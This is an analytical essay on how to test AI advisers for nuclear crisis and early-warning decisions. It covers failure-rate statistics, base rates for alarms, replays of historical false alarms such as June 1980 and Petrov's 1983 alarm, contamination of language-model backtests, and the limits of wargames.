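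Past crises also change later ones. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, which may well have made later crises safer. If so, the 1962 failure rate is too pessimistic for today. But the change also makes 1962 weaker evidence about a crisis today, whether the adviser's advice turned out well or badly.

Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough nuclear war might have left nobody to study the record. If so, anyone looking back will always find that no such war has happened, even if one was likely. People disagree about how much to correct for this, but it is another reason not to be reassured by a clean record.

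Finally, the record applies to only one version of the software, and no version will last through twenty nuclear crises, let alone 3,000. If the developers retrain the adviser or replace its model, the new version may have new faults, so strictly speaking the count restarts at zero.

### The same limit in software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI advisers. Safety rules for airliners require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing therefore cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software.

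To reduce failures, engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a vote among the outputs. As with the two sensors in the American warning system, this helps greatly only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers cannot show this by experiment at such low failure rates. Different programmers may well make the same mistake on the same hard case. A government that wanted three AI advisers to check one another would face the same problem, particularly if all three had similar training text.

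Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that if engineers start with no particular idea of a program's failure rate, and the program then runs for some period without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By an equivalent calculation, an adviser that has handled twenty crises without error has a 51 per cent chance of handling the next twenty without error.

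Self-driving cars are easier to test, as Scharre said in the CSIS debate, but they still need a lot of testing. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill people less often than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

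A car company can shorten a wait of twelve and a half years by buying more cars, and software engineers can run a program on a thousand computers at once. Nobody can or should produce nuclear crises faster to get more test data. Both industries can also learn from many smaller failures, such as minor collisions. The nearest equivalent for nuclear crises is the list of near-misses, which is much shorter and more disputed.

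### How likely an alarm is to be real

Some of an adviser's work produces far more data than one case per crisis. A warning system gives a result every day, and the right result is almost always no alarm. But measuring how well the system detects attacks is not enough to determine what an officer should believe when the alarm goes off.

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. In ten million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

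In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 a day. Ten million such days would contain 10,000 attacks. The detector would catch 9,900 of them and give about 9,990 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. The detector is the same in both cases, and only the prior, the probability of an attack before the alarm, has changed.

The three numbers in this calculation are not equally hard to find:

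- **The false-alarm rate:** About 3,000 days without a false alarm, or a little over eight years, would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent in peacetime.
- **The detection rate:** Developers can estimate it for single missiles from test launches, though not for a mass attack.
- **The prior:** Nobody has measured it, and waiting for enough attacks to do so is not an option.

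Better software would still help. If AI cut false alarms by 90 per cent, the chance that a peacetime alarm is real would rise from 1 to 9 per cent. But the false-alarm rate may rise in a crisis. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a model by the economist Thomas Schelling in which a frightened state switches on extra, less reliable warning systems. This makes it less likely to miss an attack but more likely to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 per cent during the severe crisis, the chance that an alarm is real would fall from 50 to 9 per cent.

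People already use a prior, though usually without a number. In January 2018, Hawaii's authorities sent a false warning of a North Korean missile attack. The National Academies give three reasons why the US government did not overreact: other sensors showed no attack, the warning officers immediately admitted their mistake, and officials thought North Korea was unlikely to attack Hawaii. The third reason is a low prior. The Academies then imagine the same false warning in North Korea, which has fewer independent sensors and whose officers might be afraid to admit an error. Its leaders could also have thought an American attack likely, given President Trump's recent statements.

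An AI adviser that displays "probability of attack: 60 per cent" has a prior built into it, even if nobody deliberately chose one. Suppose developers train a predictive system on simulated days and include an attack in half of them to provide plenty of examples. Unless they correct for this, the system's prior probability of an attack on any given day will in effect be 50 per cent. With the same detector as before, it would report a 99.9 per cent probability that an alarm is real, when on a quiet day the correct figure might be 1 per cent. It would still score very well when tested on more days from the same simulator. A buyer should therefore ask what prior the adviser uses, where it came from, and whether officials can change it during a crisis.

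### What Bayesian estimates add

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of an unknown rate, and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. For the adviser with twenty perfect crises, this gives a single estimate of the failure rate instead of only an upper limit. But with so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

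An optimist might expect a failure rate of 0.1 per cent and a sceptic 20 per cent. A common way to represent such beliefs is a beta distribution, which has parameters a and b and a mean of a/(a + b). Each failure adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b. The optimist starts with a = 1 and b = 999, and the sceptic with a = 1 and b = 4. After twenty successes, the optimist's estimate is 1/1,020, still about 0.1 per cent, and the sceptic's is 1/25, or 4 per cent. The successes have greatly reduced the sceptic's estimate but barely changed the optimist's, and the two still differ by a factor of about 40.

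Lundgren used this method to estimate how likely nuclear war had been between 1945 and about 2011. He wanted to know whether the world had survived because deterrence works or mainly because it had been lucky. For the Cuban missile crisis, he started with two recorded opinions. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 per cent. Lundgren gave them equal weight, for a starting estimate of 21.3 per cent. He lowered this to 11.5 per cent because the crisis had led to neither a major military attack nor a nuclear war. He then added the Cold War's other crises, which he assumed were together as dangerous as a second Cuba, and the estimate fell to 7.5 per cent for Cuba and 7.5 per cent for the others combined.

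For accidents and false alarms, Lundgren first assumed a 10 per cent chance that a standard mishap would be mistaken for an enemy attack. He then counted 100 units of such risk and one actual mistake, which lowered the chance to 1.4 per cent. The one mistake was the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. Petrov, the officer involved, reported it as false, but Lundgren counts it as a mistake by the Soviet system because Petrov had no hard evidence and went against standard procedure. Leaving out the incident lowers the estimated chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War from 34.9 to 14.6 per cent, so more than half of the estimate depends on how Lundgren classified Petrov's decision.

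Lundgren combined crises and mishaps and estimated a 44.3 per cent chance of nuclear war during the Cold War. When he halved or doubled seven of his assumptions, the estimate fell to 7.3 per cent if all the changes were optimistic and rose to 91.2 per cent if all were pessimistic. He argues that these ranges do not justify believing whatever one likes, and that the average is still the best estimate given his evidence and model. That is fair as a statistical point, but someone who trusted Bundy more than Kennedy, or thought that Petrov had simply done his job, would get a different average from the same history, and no record could settle who is right.

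The same uncertainty would affect a warning system that took its prior from his work. Spread evenly over the 44 years of the Cold War, his optimistic figure means about one nuclear war every 580 years, and his pessimistic figure about one every 18 years. If every such war began with an attack that the detector could see, the chance that an alarm is real would be about 0.5 per cent on the optimistic figure and 13 per cent on the pessimistic one. Both percentages are averages over calm and dangerous days, so neither would be right for a crisis.

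Other researchers have tried breaking the path to war into steps, since the early steps have happened and left some data. Baum and colleagues describe a model by Martin Hellman (2008) of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. It multiplies the yearly rate of events that could start such a crisis (0.06) by the chance that one does (0.33), the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this escalates to full-scale war. Hellman took the first two numbers from history, though he had only three starting events. He had no record for the last two, so he let each range from 0.1 to 0.5. The result runs from about one war in 5,000 years to one in 200, and all of this 25-fold range comes from the two steps that have never happened.

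Baum and colleagues built a broader model with fourteen ways nuclear war could start, but did not calculate a probability because they thought it would take considerable guesswork and the result would probably be quite wrong. Their choice seems more defensible for anyone who needs a number to put into an adviser, though Lundgren's attempt helps show which assumptions matter most.

The National Academies committee, whose study the US Congress ordered in 2019 legislation, came to a similar view. It found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and noted that expert judgement is often all that analysts have. It doubted that a single figure for the overall risk would help policymakers much, but thought that risk analysis could help with narrower questions, such as how likely a particular detector at a border crossing is to pick up a given level of radiation. Developers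 can test such a detector as often as they like. For the larger questions, the committee listed past near-misses and false alerts among the sources that can partly make up for the lack of nuclear wars to study, but warned that analysts will still need assumptions and expert judgement.

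## Using past crises and near-misses as test cases

Because real nuclear crises are scarce, evaluators will want to learn as much as they can from past ones. In a replay, they give the adviser only what people knew at the time of a past crisis and compare its output with what historians know now. Forecasters call this backtesting and use it routinely because it gives results the same day.

Replays let an evaluator test a current AI adviser on a past crisis, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Evaluators can also replay near-misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not, such as a false warning of attack. Replays add no crises to the twenty or so on record, so they do not lower the upper limits on the failure rate.

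### Replaying 3 June 1980

One American false alarm makes a good worked example because two senators investigated it within months. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes what each command post saw and why its staff decided that no attack was under way.

The evaluator should write down a rule for choosing cases before running any tests. Otherwise a vendor can try forty cases and report the thirty that went well. One rule would be to take every "threat assessment conference" in the senators' report, meaning an emergency call that brought in officers as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. That rule gives four cases. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile. That November, simulated data got into the live warning computers. In March 1980, one of four missiles that the Soviets launched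 in a training exercise appeared to have an unusual path, and that June a computer chip failed.

This rule excludes a similar alarm on 6 June. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that staff contained it below the level of such a conference. Excluding it loses little, because counting both alarms would count the same fault twice. The second alarm happened while the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analyses the sensor data, was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault.

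Next, the evaluator rebuilds what each person could see at each moment. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, a display at the Pentagon's command centre also showed submarine-launched missiles.

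The evaluator should therefore show the adviser two missiles on a screen at 2:26 and save NORAD's answer for a later batch. The evaluator must also withhold the cause, a faulty chip that was replacing zeros with 2s, because nobody knew it that night. The public record gives the first gap to the nearest second, but then uses vague phrases such as "after a brief period". So even in this well-documented case, the evaluator has to guess how long the adviser would have had.

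The answer key records that there was no attack, but that does not settle what the adviser should have recommended at 2:27. Hart and Goldwater thought starting the engines was prudent, since bombers have only minutes to escape and starting their engines does not commit anyone to war. The key therefore needs a second part listing the actions that were reasonable on the evidence at the time. The evaluator should write both parts before seeing the adviser's output.

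Removing the outcome from a test case doesn't remove all the hindsight. The material comes from people who were explaining a false alarm, so it contains the clues that the alarm was false and may omit some that pointed to an attack. For example, most accounts of Petrov's alarm in September 1983 give his reasons for doubting it, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also describes the tension between the Soviet Union and the West, including American plans to put new missiles in Europe. A test case that includes only Petrov's reasons is too easy. It would help to have someone who doesn't know the outcome try to guess it from the material, although such a person might be hard to find for a crisis as well known as the Cuban missile crisis.

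The evaluator then keeps the adviser on a single version and cuts off its internet access. A language model may give different answers to the same input, so the evaluator runs the adviser several times.

An adviser's estimates should be scored at every point in the case. On 3 June, staff concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the pattern of launches made no sense, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Suppose one adviser put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent after the first display, 5 per cent after NORAD's answer, and 1 per cent once the displays disagreed, while another gave 1 per cent throughout. The second adviser's estimates were at least as close to the truth at every point, but only the first adviser showed any sign of using the evidence.

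### False alarms have a right answer and crises mostly do not

These are the four false alarms that evaluators would probably reach for first:

| Case | What set off the alarm | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 1979 | Simulated attack data on live displays | Other warning systems reported no launches |
| United States, June 1980 | A faulty computer chip | Sensors were clear and displays disagreed |
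| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Only five missiles, an unreliable new satellite system, and nothing on ground radar |
| Russia, January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | It flew away from Russia |

Historians know that no attack was under way in any of the four, but they are less sure about some of the details an adviser would need. Newspapers reported in 1979 that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many people still repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. Software simulating a Soviet attack was testing the computers when its data somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

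The number of missiles is uncertain too. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him of a night-time call reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. Elsewhere, the National Security Archive says the warning screens showed 1,400. An evaluator would have to pick a number, and a leader might well want different advice about 250 missiles than about 2,200.

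Russian operators who detected the Norwegian rocket were right that something had been launched and wrong only about what it might be, so an answer key needs separate entries for "launch" and "attack". Podvig (2025), in *False alarms and incidents*, argues that understanding the danger of such accidents requires placing them in the context of nuclear doctrine, operations, and command and control. An adviser in a replay therefore needs the procedures as well as the sensor readings. If Petrov had reported a real attack, the next step could have been a "preliminary command", which, according to Chatham House, would have made the system ready for a launch order without giving one. An adviser that told him to pass the warning upwards would therefore have been wrong about the attack without recommending war.

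Political crises rarely have even this much of an answer. *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) lists facts that American leaders did not know in October 1962. The Soviet submarines that American destroyers forced to the surface carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet forces on Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff still thought an air strike followed by an invasion was the best course in the long run.

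This looks like terrible advice now. An evaluator should ask whether it was terrible given what the Chiefs knew, since the adviser in a replay gets only that information. That is harder to judge, and it depends on what probability the Chiefs should have given to the Soviets having such weapons on the island. Even the people involved disagreed about the danger they could see. C. Douglas Dillon, one of Kennedy's advisers, later said that they had not thought there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

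In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied heights on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near Kargil, and India fought to remove them. Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan preparing its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, called talk of such preparations preposterous and wrote that the arsenal was not yet operational. In a replay of Kargil, an adviser's warning of nuclear preparations would deserve credit if Riedel is right but would be a false alarm if Musharraf is.

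The most recent case has the same problem. In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. President Trump said American mediation brought about the ceasefire, but India denied it. An adviser that recommended asking Washington to step in would therefore look wise or irrelevant depending on whose account the evaluators accepted.

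Theory does not settle these disputes. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* points out that scholars treat nuclear crises as sharing a common logic but disagree about what it is. Those who believe that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level might accept a firm recommendation that others would mark as reckless.

### A test that "no attack" always passes

A one-line program that reports "no attack" whatever its input would get all four alarms in the table right, as well as every other known false alarm, and score 100 per cent.

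More cases of the same kind don't help. By Hart and Goldwater's count, American staff held 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and 3,703 routine ones. None of them involved an attack. Suppose a good adviser would catch 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm in 2 per cent of cases like the 147. It would make about three mistakes on those 147, while the one-line program that always answers "no attack" would make none.

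The 147 cases can still be used to estimate the false-alarm rate. If an adviser handled all of them correctly, and the cases were independent, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on that rate would be about 2 per cent. But none of the cases was an attack, so the adviser's detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

Developers can make an adviser worse by tuning it on these cases. Raising the threshold for sounding an alarm never lowers the score, so they end up with an adviser that classifies almost every warning as false. They might also turn Petrov's reasoning into a rule that any attack with fewer than ten missiles is a false alarm. The rule would pass the 1983 test but miss a small attack on command posts, and an adversary who learned of it could avoid triggering an alarm by launching fewer than ten missiles.

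Staff had been quick to recognise bad data, but Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether staff could have dealt with a real attack that came after similar stray data. Records of false alarms can't show this because they don't include real attacks.

Evaluators could add surprise attacks from conventional wars, such as Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973. The one-line program would fail both. Such cases test whether an adviser takes warnings seriously when leaders did not, though they contain no satellite or radar data from a missile attack. Evaluators could also edit the June 1980 record so that the radars detect missiles too, which makes "attack" the right answer. That test would be a simulation, and they would need some reason to believe that a real attack would look like the edited record.

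### Whether near-misses show danger or good safeguards

Experts disagree about how close these incidents came to nuclear war, which matters when comparing an AI adviser with the officers of the time. If those officers mostly got lucky, an adviser that only matches them is not very reassuring. If they and their procedures worked well, replacing part of the procedures with software could remove something valuable.

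Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, argues that the danger of nuclear war was real. His *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has landed tails 66 times in a row, which is weak evidence of the chance of heads. But during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 it teetered on its edge before falling, and in other near-misses it wobbled less. Hellman thinks analysts should count these near-misses too.

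He compares this with Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000. In that crash, a tyre burst, the debris ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Before then, Concorde's tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of slower aircraft, and more than 10 per cent of the failures had pierced a tank. Anyone who looked at these first two steps could have seen the danger before a fatal crash.

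The analogy is good for the early steps but weaker for the later ones. Engineers could have used leaks on other aircraft to estimate the chance of a fire. For the Soviet submarine in 1962, Hellman suggests a roughly 25 per cent chance that its crew would have used the nuclear torpedo, because one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. That is a guess from a single conversation. In his 2020 comments, he estimates the overall risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year by ruling out 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. He rules out 10 per cent by calculating that the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of lasting sixty years without nuclear war. He rejects 0.1 per cent because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a nuclear war, an argument that relies mostly on the reader finding this implausible.

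Others share his worry for different reasons. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a Chatham House study of 13 incidents, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the American false alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes when the fault lay in how they had designed and run the system.

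Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, finds the same history mostly reassuring. In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents. He found that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". The historian Francis Gavin is also sceptical of alarm, and writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

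Official judgements of the 1979 and 1980 alarms differ. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' errors. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz explained in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) why such disputes are hard to end. A pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that collisions are a serious danger and that the airline's pilots are good at avoiding them. The three also distinguished reliable learning, in which an organisation reaches a stable, shared interpretation of its experience, from valid learning, which lets it understand and predict the world. If a panel of experts all agreed on how close 1983 came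 to war, that agreement would show only reliable learning.

The two readings probably fit different incidents. In June 1980, several other checks stood between the faulty chip and a nuclear launch, including direct sensor data, NORAD's commander and the President. Tertrais's reading is more convincing there, although Sagan is right that those checks might have been weaker during a crisis. In the submarine incident, the outcome may have depended on one officer talking another down, according to one crew member. If that account is accurate, it is hard to credit the outcome to a working safeguard.

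A replay of the June 1980 alarm can show that an adviser would have recognised it as false. It cannot settle a vendor's claim that the adviser "would have prevented a nuclear war", because that also depends on what would have happened without the adviser.

### The cases that nobody can replay

The known cases are a biased sample. Lewis and colleagues warn that there may be many more incidents than the 13 they list. Governments classify the documents, and the people responsible for mistakes seldom want to discuss them. Six of the 13 incidents involve the Soviet Union or Russia and four involve the United States, with one incident counted in both groups. None involves China, France or North Korea. An adviser might therefore score well on the whole list without being tested on the state it would be asked about.

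Differences in openness also distort comparisons between countries. Britain and the United States release more information than most nuclear-armed states, so they look more accident-prone. The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks researchers can improve the lists but that secrecy will keep them incomplete.

Even American records of false alarms have gaps. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false warnings caused by computer or communications faults, and its spokesmen could only say that such warnings might happen two or three times a year. The public did not learn of another false alarm, on 28 May 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added records of the October 1979 radar error, including a White House aide's remark that he had wondered how to use his remaining four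 or five minutes.

New documents can also change which answer an evaluator considers correct. In November 1983 NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer, and historians still argue about whether Soviet leaders mistook it for preparation for a real attack. Researchers fought for 12 years to obtain a secret American review from 1990, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2018) later published Soviet documents showing that senior officials had feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. Other documents from the archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were only "rattling their pots and pans" to gain an advantage. Evaluators in 2014 and 2019 could therefore reasonably have scored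 the same adviser differently.

### Advisers that have read the histories

A large language model's training data probably includes many accounts of Petrov's decision. If an evaluator describes his situation and the model recommends treating the alarm as false, it may be analysing the evidence or recalling the story. The presence of a test case or its outcome in training data is called contamination.

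Sometimes the output shows that the adviser has used knowledge from after the crisis. Suppose that in a replay of October 1962 the adviser warns against invading Cuba because Soviet troops there have battlefield nuclear weapons. American leaders did not know this, so unless the adviser presents it as a guess, it has used later knowledge. But the same knowledge could influence the recommendation without appearing in the output, and the evaluator could then mistake hindsight for sensible caution.

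Researchers have studied this problem mainly in ordinary forecasting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that some tests on past events give away answers even to a model that has memorized nothing. It compares the evaluator to a time traveller from 2035 who asks you to bet on whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already tell you whether you won. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published data set had this sort of flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another. In a third, generated from news articles, even weak classifiers got more than 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts.

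Nuclear replays have an extreme version of this flaw. If an evaluator asks in 2026 whether the Cuban missile crisis will lead to full-scale nuclear war, the evaluator's existence strongly suggests that it didn't. An adviser that recognises a replay can therefore put the chance of nuclear war near zero without knowing anything about Khrushchev.

Small amounts of leaked information can raise a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, with 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Let p be the forecast the model would have made honestly, y the outcome, and w the fraction of the distance from p to y that leaked information moves the forecast. The error is then

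(1 − w)² × (p − y)²

Suppose an adviser with no memory of the outcome would have given a 40 per cent chance that Khrushchev would remove his missiles from Cuba. He did remove them, so the squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09. If memory always pulls the forecast towards the truth, as this calculation assumes, such leakage reduces the error most when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. Few events fit that description better than the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

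A model's memory of past crises can also mislead it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) found that confidently wrong recall harmed language models' forecasts more than having no memory of nearby facts. A model that had learned the story of the training tape might therefore do badly on an accurate replay of the November 1979 false alarm, and that failure would reveal little about how it would handle a new alarm.

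None of this proves that contamination explains most good backtests. Zhang and Stadie tested frontier models and found one clear sign of leakage around a training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. They found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. But they used ordinary forecasting questions, most of which must have attracted far less writing than the Cuban missile crisis.

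Contamination is also hard to detect from scores alone. A common method compares a model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie gave five leading models only questions whose answers became known after their cutoffs, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally read as contamination. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, and that knowledge goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of extra scores can distinguish this legitimate knowledge from contamination. An evaluator needs an outside reference, such as a comparable model that has not seen the answers, or many similar events on both sides of a known cutoff, which nuclear crises are too rare to provide.

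### Disguised cases, closed archives and old text

Telling the model to forget everything after a certain date is the easiest remedy, but it does not work well. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that such instructions only partly suppress later facts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced them almost exactly, and neither instructions to respect historical boundaries nor masking prevented this.

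Masking means disguising a case by removing names and dates. An evaluator might write that a superpower has discovered a rival's missile sites on an island 90 miles from its coast. Most readers would recognise Cuba at once, and a language model probably would too. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) warns that disguised cases can keep clues to the original and that the disguise may change the task. If the evaluator moves the island 2,000 miles away, for example, the missiles take longer to arrive and the right advice may change. The evaluator can ask the model whether it recognises the case, and a yes is useful, but a model that says no may still remember the case when prompted differently.

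Unpublished archives are more promising for false alarms. A government that still has its logs of the 147 conferences could test an adviser on them, and the details have probably never been on the internet. The main drawback is that outsiders could not check the result. The cases would also still be one-sided, and the adviser might already have seen them if the government had published them or given them to the developer for training. A buyer should ask who has had access to the archive, and should be suspicious if the team that built the adviser also prepared the test.

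A more ambitious remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) introduced a series of such models, partly because ordinary models contain hidden associations, such as a link between "Enron" and "bankrupt". For Cuba, developers would need text from before October 1962, without later forewords, corrections or reprints. That would leave them much less text than a modern model learns from. Even if this model gave excellent advice on Cuba, it would be a different model from the one on sale. Zhang and Stadie similarly argue that a truly clean model would be too outdated to stand in for the one under test.

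Evaluators can also use events that happened after they got the model. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) calls this the simplest and most obvious solution, but notes that economists do not yet have much data from after the models' release. Nuclear evaluators have far less. A model released in August 2024 cannot have memorized the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but that model is now old, and a newer one may have been trained on accounts of the fighting. Recording a model's forecasts during a live crisis would avoid this problem, but evaluators would have to wait for a crisis to occur.

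The model's release date is safer to use than the developer's stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It might have guessed, since people were already discussing the visit in October.

An adviser that can search the web needs a further check, because search engines do not reliably respect date limits. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, an incorrectly dated page leaked later information. Other results did date from before 2020, but seemed to appear because of what happened at the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "Khrushchev" limited to September 1962 might similarly favour documents that became important in October. Giving the adviser a fixed set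 of documents, including reports nobody later cared about, would be safer.

### Rules and predictive models fitted to the same cases

Rule-based software can also benefit from hindsight, as a language model can. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of a missile attack. After that month's false alarms, the Air Force told him that under most conditions he should first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. Software with the new instruction would pass a replay of the 3 June false alarm, but people wrote the instruction in response to that night, so passing would not be evidence that the rule is good, even if it is a very good one.

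Developers' knowledge of past crises can also bias tests of predictive systems. With twenty crises, developers can train on nineteen, test on the one they left out, and repeat this until they have tested on each crisis once. This keeps the outcome of each test crisis out of the training data. But the developers have read about all twenty, and they choose the inputs. If they include "private channel between leaders" because they know it mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, they have used their knowledge of that crisis to design a system they will then test on it. They may also try fifty combinations of inputs and keep the one with the best score. To reduce these problems, they could hand over the finished system before another team chooses the test cases, though that team would have to choose from the same small set of famous crises.

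## Testing the adviser in wargames and simulations

Evaluators can invent new crises when they run out of past ones. A simulated crisis need not resemble anything in the adviser's training data, and it can include an actual attack, which records of false alarms don't. Evaluators can also run it a thousand times to see what follows from each option, not only the one a leader chose.

A simulation consists of a scenario, players, and rules that turn the players' moves into outcomes. A wargame is a simulation in which the players make decisions in a conflict. The players can be humans, AI models or both, so evaluators can have an AI adviser brief a human player or play a side itself.

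### How the rules decide whether advice was good

Wargame and simulation designers can base some rules on measurements, such as how far a bomber flies on a full tank. They also need rules for how an adversary reacts to a threat or an attack, and for nuclear weapons they have almost nothing to measure.

Suppose an adviser recommends a limited nuclear strike. The simulation's designers score the result as +10 if the adversary backs down, −100 if it retaliates, and 0 if the leader does nothing. If they assume that the adversary backs down 95 per cent of the time, the strike scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 on average, which is better than doing nothing. If they assume 85 per cent, it scores 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse. Running the simulation a million times would make either score very precise but wouldn't show which assumption is right. The historical record can't show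 this either, because no state has ever used a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed opponent.

The people running a wargame can also change its rules partway through. In 2002 the US military held a huge exercise called Millennium Challenge, in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sank much of the American fleet with simulated missiles and small boats. The controllers then refloated the ships so the exercise could continue. An adviser that had warned the Americans about this attack would have been right until the controllers changed the outcome.

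### How far human wargames resemble real decisions

Human players can supply the adversary's reactions, so the designers don't have to guess all of them. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) reports that scholars have found people act more like real decision-makers in wargames than they do when answering surveys, because choices in a game have consequences. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds that the discussion after a game can reveal why players acted as they did. This is plausible, but a wargame can be more realistic than a survey and still be unrealistic, and there is no way to check by comparing a nuclear wargame with a nuclear war.

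The players who most resembled real leaders were the senior American officials who took part in Cold War games. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied declassified records of games in which these officials faced a possible nuclear war. They decided not to launch, partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

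Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's article, that the historical answer to the question in the article's title is an almost unqualified no. The games therefore match the record, but a game whose rules prevented anyone from launching would match it too, just as a program that always reports "no attack" passes every false-alarm test. The players' reasons are better evidence than their restraint because historians can compare those reasons with what leaders said in real crises, although the players knew that nobody would die.

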